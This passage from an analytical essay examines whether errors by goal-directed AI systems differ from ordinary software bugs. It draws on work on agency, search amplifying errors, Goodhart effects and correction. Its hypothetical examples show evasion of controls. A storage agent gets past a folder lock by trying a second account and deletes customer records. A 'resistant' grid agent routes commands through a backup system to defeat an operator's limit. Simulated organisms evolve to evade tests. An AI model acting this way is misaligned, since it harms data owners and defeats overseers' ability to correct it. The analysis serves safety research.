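Whether these errors were honest mistakes did not determine how far they spread. Shortly after the AT&T failure, a rumour went round that hackers had been inside the New York switch at the time. AT&T was certain that hackers were not to blame and could reproduce the failure on test equipment. But if a hacker had forced that switch to reset, its recovery would have crashed the neighbouring switches in the same way.

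So the premise is false as a general claim about honest errors. Whether an error burns out depends on the coupling between systems, meaning how readily a failure in one causes a failure in another. The damage also depends on how many systems a single mistake can reach at once. Suppose the storage agent from the earlier example deletes customer records. If the company's backup mirrors every change immediately, the backup loses them too. A copy from last week on a disconnected disk survives, whatever the agent's reasons for deleting them.

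People can measure and change this coupling to some extent. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes models and simulations that engineers can use to predict when a service is vulnerable. After its outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity the health checks can remove and would slow incoming work when queues grow. A defender of the locality argument can fairly say that errors burn out where people have done such work. That premise is much narrower, and people have to check it for each system they put AI into.

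A bug does not adapt to attempts to contain it, so its R does not rise in response to them. Engineers can still make a metastable failure worse if they change the system without understanding the failure, as Huang and colleagues warn, but they can then undo the change and try something else. The AWS engineers tried several remedies before one worked, and the failed attempts did not make the lease manager more resistant to the next one.

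Carlsmith draws a similar contrast between passive damage and power-seeking agents. He thinks an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory is a better analogy for such agents, although it lacks their agency. The virus can become harder to contain as it spreads, which leaves much less room for trial and error.

Copying can defeat containment even without agency if the copies vary. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms multiplied. After each mutation, Ofria's system tested the new organism in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying during the test and resume afterwards. Ofria then randomized the test conditions so that the organisms could not easily detect them. The organisms evolved to speed up their copying only some of the time, so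 some passed the test by chance.

In that experiment, Ofria's tests removed the organisms they caught, and the ones they missed multiplied, though none had planned to escape. An ordinary bug doesn't produce varied copies of itself, so containment can't select for copies that evade it. An agent that looks for another route when blocked could get around a barrier in a single run, without making copies.

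## What it means for a system to pursue a goal around obstacles

One old test for telling minds from mechanisms is whether they look for another route when something is in the way. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going around it. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. He can change his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block them.

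James also described experiments on a headless frog. If acid irritates its right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists took this as evidence that the spinal cord acts for a purpose. They argued that a mere mechanism would not switch feet, just as pulling one trigger of a shotgun does not fire the other barrel. James did not decide whether they were right, but he adopted their principle that choosing means to an end is the mark of a mind. He called the boundary of the mental "certainly vague".

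For people who want to contain an error, a goal-directed system is one that tends to reach the same outcome from different starting points, and by different means when one is blocked. In the frog's case, they need to know that blocking one foot won't stop the wiping, whether or not the frog has a mind.

### Plasticity and persistence

The philosopher Ernest Nagel, in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977), defended an account of goals that requires no mind. According to Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Nagel rejected the view that goals require intentions because it can't make sense of a tadpole's development into a frog. He relied on two marks of a system's behaviour:

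- **Plasticity.** The system can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points.
- **Persistence.** Within limits, the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal.

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau illustrates both marks with the blood of mammals, which stays at about 90% water. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys and muscles change how fast they remove water from the blood or release water into it.

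A marble in a bowl also has both marks of goal-directedness. It ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, and it rolls back when nudged. Nagel accepted that without a further condition, the term "goal-directed" would apply to "well nigh all processes". He therefore required that the balance between disturbance and correction come from the system's structure and not just from the laws of nature. The Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, meets this condition. If somebody disconnects it from the engine, the position of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed. Bedau objects that the marble also meets the condition, since nothing returns it to the bottom once somebody smashes the bowl. He concludes that the approach fails because it tries to define goals without reference to value.

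The dispute matters less for containment. The marble recovers from a push, but a small block of wood on the side of the bowl will stop it from rolling back down. Recovering from disturbances is a different ability from getting around obstacles, and people building a barrier only need to worry about systems that can get around obstacles.

### From a rolling ball to a robot

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) offers a similar definition that also covers software. An optimizing system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess in small steps. If somebody changes the guess from 1.3 to 1.7 mid-run, the program still arrives at the same answer. Most code isn't like this. Overwriting an important variable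 in a web server is likely to crash it or make it return something wrong.

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system too, though a weak one, because a barrier on the slope can stop it. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A sufficiently intelligent robot would move the ball over the barrier, so the ball and robot together can withstand many more kinds of interference. Flint concludes that "a continuous gradient of increasing robustness" separates systems that optimize from those that don't.

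The robot also makes the system fragile in a new way. One tiny change to its code might stop it, while another, such as a reversed sign, might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. No tiny change to the valley would send the ball uphill. An ordinary bug can therefore cause either a crash or skilful pursuit of the wrong goal, and investigators who trace a failure to a bug still have to find out which of these it caused.

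### Agents that would act differently if the world did

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This excludes systems that bring about an outcome by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

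Their main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It ends up where it intended 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 30%. Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. The chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left to end up on the right. On the original ice, nobody could tell this mouse by watching it from a clockwork mouse that always goes right, and both would do equally well. After the change, the clockwork mouse would get the cheese only 30% of the time.

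The same kind of experiment can distinguish what a system pursues from what it merely causes. The storage agent, for example, deletes customer records, which frees up space and harms the company. If deleting files no longer freed up space, the agent would presumably try something else, but it would carry on as before if deleting the records no longer harmed the company. So the agent deletes the records to free up space, and the harm is a side effect.

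A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. If somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But the designers would probably have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, for AI systems that learn by trial and error, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer adapts once training is over.

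*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a rival approach that doesn't depend on how a machine came about. A machine counts as an agent if someone can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs and its behaviour as a solution to a POMDP, a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't observe everything that matters.

Both approaches help in thinking about barriers. If a barrier has to stop a system this afternoon, only the finished system's ability to respond matters. Over a period of years, though, developers will probably retrain the system, and if a version that gets past the barrier produces better results, they may keep it.

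### Planning with a model of the world

Carlsmith sets a stricter standard, which he calls agentic planning. The system must make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world to predict what its actions would lead to and choosing actions whose outcomes score well by its criteria. It only has to work enough like this for people to predict its behaviour from the description, and it needn't contain an explicit formula for its objective.

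Carlsmith counts the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero as planners and, more tentatively, various self-driving cars. He excludes thermostats, rolling balls and forest fires. He leaves open whether AlphaStar qualifies, because its complex, flexible strategies in the computer game StarCraft don't show whether it represents the long-term consequences of its actions. A system that writes a plan on request qualifies only if it does so to promote an objective of its own.

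Planning can also make an attempt to get past a barrier harder to detect. James described a frog under an upturned jar of water that explores restlessly until it finds a way around the rim. An alarm triggered by bumps against the jar would detect this frog. A planner with a good model could foresee the obstacle and go straight to the rim without setting off the alarm.

### The definitions applied to hard cases

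The table below applies these standards to seven systems. Flint judges the rolling ball, Kenton and colleagues judge the thermostat, and Carlsmith judges the ball, the thermostat, the fire and game-playing programs. The other verdicts come from applying their definitions, and some are debatable. The column on changing policy considers only the finished system, not its makers.

| System | Other means when blocked | Plasticity and persistence | Optimizing system | Would change its policy | Plans with a model |
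|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing program | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ball rolling downhill | No | Yes | Weakly | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes, for temperature | No | No |
| Forest fire | Spreads every way at once | Yes | Yes, while fuel lasts | No | No |
| Computer worm | Only those built in | Yes | Yes, while vulnerable computers remain | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, on the board | Yes, on the board | Yes, on the board | If the change reaches its model of the game | Yes |
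| Coding agent | Often | Yes | Yes | If it reads about the change | Plausibly |

The crashing program meets none of the standards, and the coding agent meets most of them at least some of the time, so people who contrast the two are describing a real difference. The disagreements are about the systems that fall between them.

Carlsmith notes that the researcher Katja Grace often uses fire as an example of something that isn't an agent but meets many proposed definitions of one. A fire can get through a gap in a firebreak without searching for it, because it spreads along every available path at once. Enough random attempts can thus achieve some of what a search would. The Morris worm benefited similarly from having thousands of copies trying at once. Its author had also built in a way around one defence, so the worm and its author together were an agent in the sense of Kenton and colleagues,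 though the released worm by itself was not.

The chess engine meets even Carlsmith's strict standard, but it can get around only the obstacles its opponent creates on the board. Carlsmith therefore adds a separate condition, strategic awareness, for the systems that worry him most. Their models of the world must be broad enough to represent what would happen if, for example, they tried to stop people from turning them off. The Go program AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

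The test proposed by Kenton and colleagues doesn't give a single answer for coding agents. A coding agent's underlying model usually stays fixed after training, and other policies that no longer change after training fail the test. But Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because one can tell a person that circumstances have changed, and one can tell a coding agent too. Its response could be described as a new policy or as the same policy with a new input, because, as Kenton and colleagues accept, what counts as a decision depends on which variables people include in the causal model.

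### A navigation app and a snowbound road

Goal pursuit and bugs can also occur in the same system. Suppose a navigation app has just been updated to account for reported collisions and to steer drivers away from expected congestion more aggressively. On an icy day, seven collisions occur within half an hour on the main road from a ski resort. The next best route is a county road that can carry 400 vehicles an hour, so the app limits diversions to that number. However, it applies the limit to each collision separately, so it can send up to 2,800 vehicles an hour onto the county road.

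Over two hours, the app sends 5,000 vehicles onto a road that could have carried 800. The road has no phone reception, so the app doesn't detect the resulting 14-mile traffic jam and keeps sending cars. Hundreds of people spend the night stranded in the snow.

The app routes around obstacles by design. It has both of Nagel's marks and is probably an optimizing system in Flint's sense. It is less clear whether it meets Carlsmith's standard, because the app chooses the routes but the drivers carry them out. Yet a bug in how the app counted diversions caused the jam, and the app's lack of information from the road made it much worse.

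The app's search for routes made the bug harder to contain. If the police had closed the county road and reported the closure, the app would have looked for the next best road and might have overloaded that one too. But the app was not working against people who wanted to prevent a jam. Accurate reports of stationary traffic would have made it send drivers elsewhere, because it is built partly to avoid congestion.

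The storage agent responds differently to information about what is in its way. The lock on the folder blocked the agent's goal, so the agent looked for a way past it. The app's harm conflicted with the app's goal, and better information would have reduced that harm. One therefore has to ask both whether a system pursues a goal around obstacles and whether the barrier that would prevent the harm is an obstacle to that goal.

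### Pseudo-agents

Arguments about catastrophic AI often assume a much stronger form of goal pursuit than the storage agent's, called utility maximization. A utility maximizer always does whatever most increases a particular measure of how good outcomes are, given its beliefs. It therefore has reason to seize anything that might help, potentially including all the resources in the universe. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) questions whether AI systems will be utility maximizers. She calls systems that push towards particular goals without being maximizers "pseudo-agents".

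No physical system can do the computations that full maximization requires, so people are pseudo-agents too. Grace describes something like a spectrum with a thermostat at one end. A thermostat that intelligently controls the windows is further along, and a system that would buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees is much further along. The spectrum may have more than one dimension, because a system could evaluate its options consistently without tending to make itself more consistent.

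Grace is mainly interested in "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome more likely but are even less like maximizers than people are. For example, a household robot might run on a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy a house reliably, but because it wouldn't search for new ways to do so, there would be little reason to expect it to succeed in unfamiliar situations. If the broom cupboard were locked and no rule covered that, the robot would probably stay where it was, rather like James's filings.

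Grace argues that buyers may not want much more than this. A system that pursues goals is useful because it spares its user from working out a strategy. But if strong maximizers tend to do damage whenever their goal is slightly wrong, their users will suffer some of the damage, and many will choose something weaker. Employers often prefer people who follow rules predictably over people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace doesn't expect the market to find the safest level of goal-directedness, since some of the harm will fall on people other than the users.

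### Why long tasks favour persistence

Carlsmith sees pressure in the other direction, toward systems that plan. Planning is a powerful and general way to get things done in complex, unfamiliar surroundings that allow little trial and error, and many of the tasks people want to automate involve such surroundings. Training a planner might also be the cheapest way to automate a wide range of tasks, or planning might emerge in a sophisticated system without anyone intending it. He gives usefulness the most weight, but warns that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. For example, someone might have expected driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but self-driving cars had little of this when he wrote.

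He also doubts that the contrast between rules and plans is as clear as it looks, because all complex thinking consists of many simpler steps. Several modules could even plan together if none of them plans alone. In his example, separate systems propose business plans, predict earnings, check whether a plan is legal and divide it into tasks.

The length of a task can add to the pressure. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of meeting an obstacle. One system gives up at the first obstacle, while another gets around nine obstacles out of ten. If obstacles occur independently, their chances of finishing are as follows:

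| Length of task | Gives up at any obstacle | Gets around nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 60% | 95% |
| 100 steps | 0.6% | 61% |

If developers reward finished tasks, a system that keeps trying gets about 1.6 times as much reward on the short task as one that gives up, and about 100 times as much on the long task. Training on long tasks should therefore favour persistence.

This is an argument for persistence, not maximization. Developers probably want the system to get around most of the obstacles in training, such as a missing file. Grace could reply that a system might learn many habits for dealing with such obstacles and still be a fairly weak pseudo-agent. People have to measure whether those habits extend to locks and refusals.

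Events since 2022 partly support each side. Grace described a possible economy in which most demand was for systems that transform inputs in a known way without trying to bring anything about. The million real coding-agent tasks that Google reviewed show substantial demand for systems that carry out tasks. But the overeagerness Google found in them is closer to Grace's picture of systems that behave like someone trying to do a particular job than to a picture of systems trying to control everything.

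### A sharp line or a continuum

To separate bugs sharply from goal pursuit, a definition would have to sort hard cases the same way whoever applies it, and barriers would have to work against bugs but fail against goal pursuit. None of these definitions meets both conditions. Okasha points out that Nagel and others in the older debate assumed that goal-directedness is an objective category in nature, and he doubts that the assumption was justified. Carlsmith's planning standard comes closest, since foresight lets a system avoid obstacles it has never encountered, but he too thinks that similarity to human planning is a matter of degree, along several dimensions.

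Even if systems differ only along a continuum, a crashing program and a coding agent can be very far apart on it. The further apart two systems are, the weaker evidence about one becomes as a guide to the other. The ability needed to get past a barrier also depends on the barrier. A low fence stops a rolling ball but not a robot that can lift the ball over it, while a locked steel door might stop both. The ball and the robot can therefore differ in kind at the fence but not at the door. People can often test for such a difference by blocking a system and watching whether it tries something else.

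Some of these thresholds are low. The storage agent only had to try a second account to get past the lock on the folder, and a weak pseudo-agent could do that if it habitually tried other accounts. Grace's argument is therefore more reassuring about AI systems taking over the world than about AI systems deleting a company's records.

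## How searching for a solution enlarges a small error

The storage agent got past the lock on the folder in two tries. Most barriers are harder to get past, but even one that stops nearly every attempt may fail against a system that can make hundreds of them.

### Many tries at the same barriers

Imagine three barriers, one behind another, each of which stops 99% of whatever reaches it. If they fail independently, an error that arrives once gets past all three with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now give a process 500 independent tries at each barrier. It fails at a barrier only if all 500 tries fail, so its chance of getting past one barrier is

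1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

and its chance of getting past all three is 0.993³, or about 98%.

The process does so well partly because it keeps its progress. If every failure sent it back to the first barrier, it would need about a million tries on average. Because it can keep working at the barrier it has reached, it needs about 100 tries per barrier, or 300 in all.

None of this requires intelligence, since a program that blindly retries has the same 98% chance. Intelligence reduces the number of tries needed. For example, if one of 100 options works, a process that never repeats an option needs at most 100 tries.

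The 98% figure depends on three assumptions. First, the tries are independent. If "a 1% gap" means that one lock in 100 is open, trying a closed lock 500 times achieves nothing, and the chance of getting past all three barriers stays at one in a million. Second, the process can make hundreds of tries at each barrier. With only five, it gets past all three about once in 8,500 times. Third, nobody notices the failed tries or responds to them.

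The last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that each failed try has some chance of raising an alarm, and that an alarm ends the whole attempt. If the gap is p and the chance of an alarm is a, a process with plenty of tries gets past a barrier with a probability of about p / (p + (1 − p)a). With 500 tries per barrier, the results are:

| Chance that a failed try raises an alarm | Gets past one barrier | Gets past all three |
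|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 74% |
| 1% | 50% | 13% |
| 10% | 9% | about 1 in 1,300 |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in a million |

An alarm that catches only one failed try in ten therefore restores most of the protection without improving the barriers. It helps less against a planner, which makes fewer failed tries.

### Choosing by a flawed score

Retrying gives a small error more chances to get through, whereas choosing the best of many options favours the options with the largest errors.

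Suppose someone scores equally good options, and each score has a random error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). With only one option, the expected error is 0. If the person picks the highest-scoring of ten, that option probably came first because its score was too high, and its expected error is about 1.5. The table also shows what happens when the options differ in quality, with a spread equal to that of the errors.

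| Options compared | Error of the top option, if all are equally good | Error of the top option, if quality varies as much as the noise | Quality of that option, above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described this problem in business decisions. An executive who always picks the project with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if the analysts are honest and each estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favors projects whose value was overestimated.

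The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, the expected disappointment with three equally good options is 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the executive picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.07, and the executive picks the best option 98% of the time.

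The storage agent shows how this could turn a rare mistake into a likely one. Suppose the agent classifies 200 folders as clutter and is wrong about two of them, which hold customer records. If it deleted one of the 200 at random, it would delete records 1% of the time. But its goal is to free up space, so it starts with the largest folder. If the folders of records are larger than the real clutter, it will delete records first every time, even though it has no aim to destroy them and misclassified only 1% of the 200 folders.

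*Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) uses draws from a standard normal distribution to show how selection can make a very unlikely outcome almost certain. A single draw exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly does.

In the other example, a search draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the result is above the middle about 51% of the time. This rises to 93% with 1,000 draws and practically 100% with 10,000, because numbers close to 1 can be slightly further from 0.499 than any number close to 0. If 0.499 is changed to 0.501, the results are reversed. The change of 0.002 therefore has little effect on a weak search but moves the result of a strong one to the opposite end of the range.

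Garrabrant adds that "any optimization at all", not only adversarial optimization, has drastic effects on small probabilities and errors. The locality argument infers that an error is random because nobody aimed it at harm. If Garrabrant is right, that inference fails wherever a search has chosen among options.

### When a harder search makes things worse

A larger error can come with a better result. In the last column of the table, real quality rises along with the error, so the person choosing is disappointed but still better off for having compared more options. Whether real quality keeps rising depends on the kind of error.

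Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied scores that are the sum of true value and an independent error. If the error is light-tailed, as normally distributed noise is, very large errors are extremely rare. The expected true value of the selected options then keeps rising as selection gets stricter, provided true value has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, as wealth is, a few errors are far larger than the rest. If true value also has a sufficiently lighter tail, almost every option with an extreme score has an extreme error, and the expected true value of these options falls back to that of an option picked at random.

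Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which raising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs trained on human judgements to score a language model's answers, and the scores looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, though Kwa and colleagues think the errors of such models are probably not independent of quality.

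Experiments have found that choosing from more candidate answers can lower accuracy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model produce up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one. As the number of answers grew, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. More answers meant more unusual ones, which the reward model was bad at judging. When they lowered the scores of unusual answers, accuracy on the mathematics problems was still 81.1% at 512 answers. This helped less on the reasoning tasks, where picking the most typical answer without using the reward model worked best.

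Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that for a broad class of selection methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. So if quality has risen and then started to fall, adding more options won't make it rise again.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, ran a test closer to physical accidents, using a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a checker scored each one for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately gave the checker errors, such as noise of about 10 centimetres in its predictions of where objects would be. In one analysis, they excluded every movement the checker predicted to be unsafe. The number of decisions in which an unsafe movement still got through rose from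 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. No rule based on the checker's predictions could have removed these movements, because the checker predicted they were safe.

Yet searching with a faulty checker still made the robot safer on average. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of checker error, going from 1 candidate (no search) to 75 reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. An accurate checker reduced it to 4.5%, so the errors eliminated about four fifths of the safety improvement. In a few tasks, searching with a faulty checker made the robot more dangerous. When the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from 40% of runs with 5 candidates to 80% with 50, although there were only ten runs of each.

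### Objectives that leave something out

The score discussed so far measures the right thing inaccurately. A score can also measure some of what people value with perfect accuracy and leave out the rest.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, such as a website's revenue and its users' well-being. People want more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of these attributes and keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

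One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and that none can fall below zero. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, with all four attributes at 5, so anyone judging the system by its early results would see a clear improvement. But the objective is then only 10, and the system can raise it to about 14.1 by reducing diversity and well-being to zero. The total is then also about 14.1, which is less than at the start.

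In this example the loss is small because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as one likes under two conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

Under these conditions, any fixed objective that leaves out an attribute eventually makes people worse off, whatever method the robot uses to pursue it. The proof assumes that the robot can keep pursuing the objective without limit.

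The result fails if the robot can keep the omitted attributes as they were, since any gain in the objective is then a real gain. It can also fail if people update the objective or switch the robot off in time. Updating guarantees an improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with the updates. Whether an agent would accept the updates is a separate question.

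Similar results hold in other mathematical models with different assumptions. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered too few kinds of flawed objective. An objective might instead include everything people value but simplify it, and Cross and colleagues show that such objectives can be catastrophic too.

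A railway junction with four possible settings illustrates how searching can enlarge a small error. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. An agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. The trains would crash a quarter of the time if the agent chose a setting at random, but they always crash if it chooses the one it values most. The example proves only that such an agent could pass a check for 75% agreement, not that training is likely to produce one. An agent whose only mistake was to undervalue the 0.4 setting would still choose the 0.9 setting and do no harm.

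Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closest to stating a difference in kind. They describe conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to get a change accepted, so it would have to be good at its job to do serious damage. This is in tension with the Google DeepMind view that mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, though the paper discusses mistaken objectives, which DeepMind classifies separately.

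Their result depends on strong assumptions. For the basic theorem, they assume that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, which is obviously untrue of people's values. They relax this assumption by letting an agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the problem remains. They also assume that people specify the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment.

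### A dangerous plan that nobody wanted

All these models involve something that pursues an objective. The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) argues that the danger doesn't come from that pursuit. It tells the story of a language model that predicts text very well but has no wants, no memory between answers and no plans of its own, so it would fail most tests of goal-directedness.

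A user asks a model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would prompt the model for ideas, have it write code for each idea and run the code. The user reads the program and decides not to run it.

If the user had run the program, it might well have crashed, or it might have placed a large number of unwanted orders. In the essay's worst case, copies of the model would have improved the program until it became a capable agent devoted to paperclips. The model suggested the program because training had made it good at finding effective answers, and a program that pursues the goal by itself is one, not in order to become an agent. On this view, the danger is that being very good at general tasks "makes dangerous things accessible".

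If that is correct, the important distinction is between systems produced by a strong search and all others, and whether a system is an agent matters little. The search may have happened entirely in training, as it did in the story. A crashing program is in the safe group, because its programmer selected the code for doing its job and nothing selected what it does when it fails. When a strong search selects a plan for its results, the plan brings all of its side effects, which may be larger the more effective the plan is.

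The story also shows why agency still matters. The program did no harm because a person read it first, and a written plan can't look for another way to be carried out. The essay's author accepts that it is easier to avoid optimizing the wrong things without an agent. So search alone undermines the claim that honest errors are random, but it doesn't get past human review. Review is a weaker safeguard if the reviewer can't tell a good plan from one that only looks good, because the reviewer's judgement is then another flawed score.

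### Bounded searches and searching defenders

Real searches are much weaker than those in the proofs. Optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a search selects by its measure, has to increase enormously before normally distributed errors grow much. Going from 1,000 options to a million raises the expected error of the top option only from 3.2 to about 4.9. Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' law: even if people can convey very little about what they want, some objective combined with limited optimization pressure gives a better result than they started with. They acknowledge that their theorem may not apply to a system whose training has ended, because it is no longer explicitly optimizing its objective. But it is hard to know how much pressure is too much. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, there was no sign in the accuracy figures that accuracy was about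 to fall, and anyone without the correct answers would have seen only rising scores.

A search can also find safe plans if its measure includes safety and allows for its own errors. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each uncertain estimate with what one believed beforehand, which lowers the high estimates. Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) explains the method, and one reader gave an example in which it changes the decision. Ten boxes contain gold coins. One is accurately labelled 50. The other nine contain 45 each, but their labels are unreliable, and the highest is 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, whereas someone who allows for the noise takes the box marked 50. Other readers objected that the correction is only as good as one's knowledge of the noise. If all the options are equally uncertain, the correction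 usually lowers the scores without changing which option ranks highest.

Defenders can also search for gaps. Suppose each of the three barriers has a single 1% gap, and the people who built them first make 500 tries of the same kind against each barrier, closing any gap they find. They will miss the gap in a given barrier 0.7% of the time. The process with 500 tries per barrier will then get past all three about three times in ten million, instead of 98% of the time.

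This assumes that defenders try the same sorts of things as the process they want to stop, and that closing one gap doesn't open another. If the gap were a hundred times narrower, their 500 tries would find it only about 5% of the time, while a process that could make 50,000 tries would almost certainly get through. Unlike with an ordinary bug, safety against an agent that searches depends on defenders searching at least as hard as it does, or noticing its failed tries early enough to stop it.

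## Mistaken beliefs, mistaken objectives and the acceptance of correction

Noticing an agent's failed attempts is useful only if someone can then stop the agent. Whether ordering it to stop is enough depends partly on what the agent has got wrong, and "competent but mistaken" covers several different cases.

### One power line, three agents

In the example that Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind give of a mistake, an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. The same line could burn out in other ways:

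- **The uninformed agent** wants what the operators want, a reliable supply of electricity, but the maintenance record exists only on paper. It has a mistaken belief, meaning that its picture of the facts is false although its objective is the intended one.
- **The compliant agent** has read the record. But its developers rewarded it for the amount of power it delivered each month, and wear on the lines didn't affect the reward. It has a mistaken objective, so it overloads the line knowingly. If an operator orders it to reduce the load, it obeys.
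- **The resistant agent** has the same record and the same mistaken objective, but it treats the order as an obstacle. When the operator lowers the line's limit in the control software, the agent sends its commands through a backup system that still has the old limit.

| Agent | What is wrong | Does telling it about the line help? | Does an order to reduce the load help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | A belief | Yes | Yes |
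| Compliant | The objective | No | Yes |
| Resistant | The objective | No | No |

None of the three agents aims at harm. An operator can stop the compliant agent about as easily as a faulty program, if somebody notices the problem before the line burns out. So when a person's order is what limits the harm, resistance to correction makes an agent's failure different in kind from a software bug, but a mistaken objective alone does not.

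### Reasons inside and outside the system

Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misalignment by where the reason for the harm lies. A reason is *intrinsic* if the AI system could in principle predict it, which means it must be present in the system or its training. The system needn't be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads information from a model's internal activity, to detect it. A reason is *extrinsic* if it lies in the system's surroundings. They call harm misalignment if it happens for intrinsic reasons that the designers wouldn't endorse, and a mistake if it happens for extrinsic reasons.

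Some cases are easy to classify. If a system jokes about death to a user at a funeral, but has no information that the user is there, the reason for the failure is extrinsic. If a system rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority, the reason is intrinsic, since part of the system evaluates applicants differently depending on their group. The loan system counts as misaligned even if it is a simple scoring program that cannot resist correction.

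A harder case is a system that trades stocks. Its developers reward it for making money and penalize it when they catch it trading on inside information, so in effect they reward undetected fraud. This training may select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step. Shah and colleagues classify this as misalignment because the harm stems from the training.

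That seems right, and it is a problem for the locality argument. The trader's belief is sincere, but training selected it for its profitable effects, so it isn't an unoptimized error. Correcting it with facts may also not last if further training rewards the system for forgetting them.

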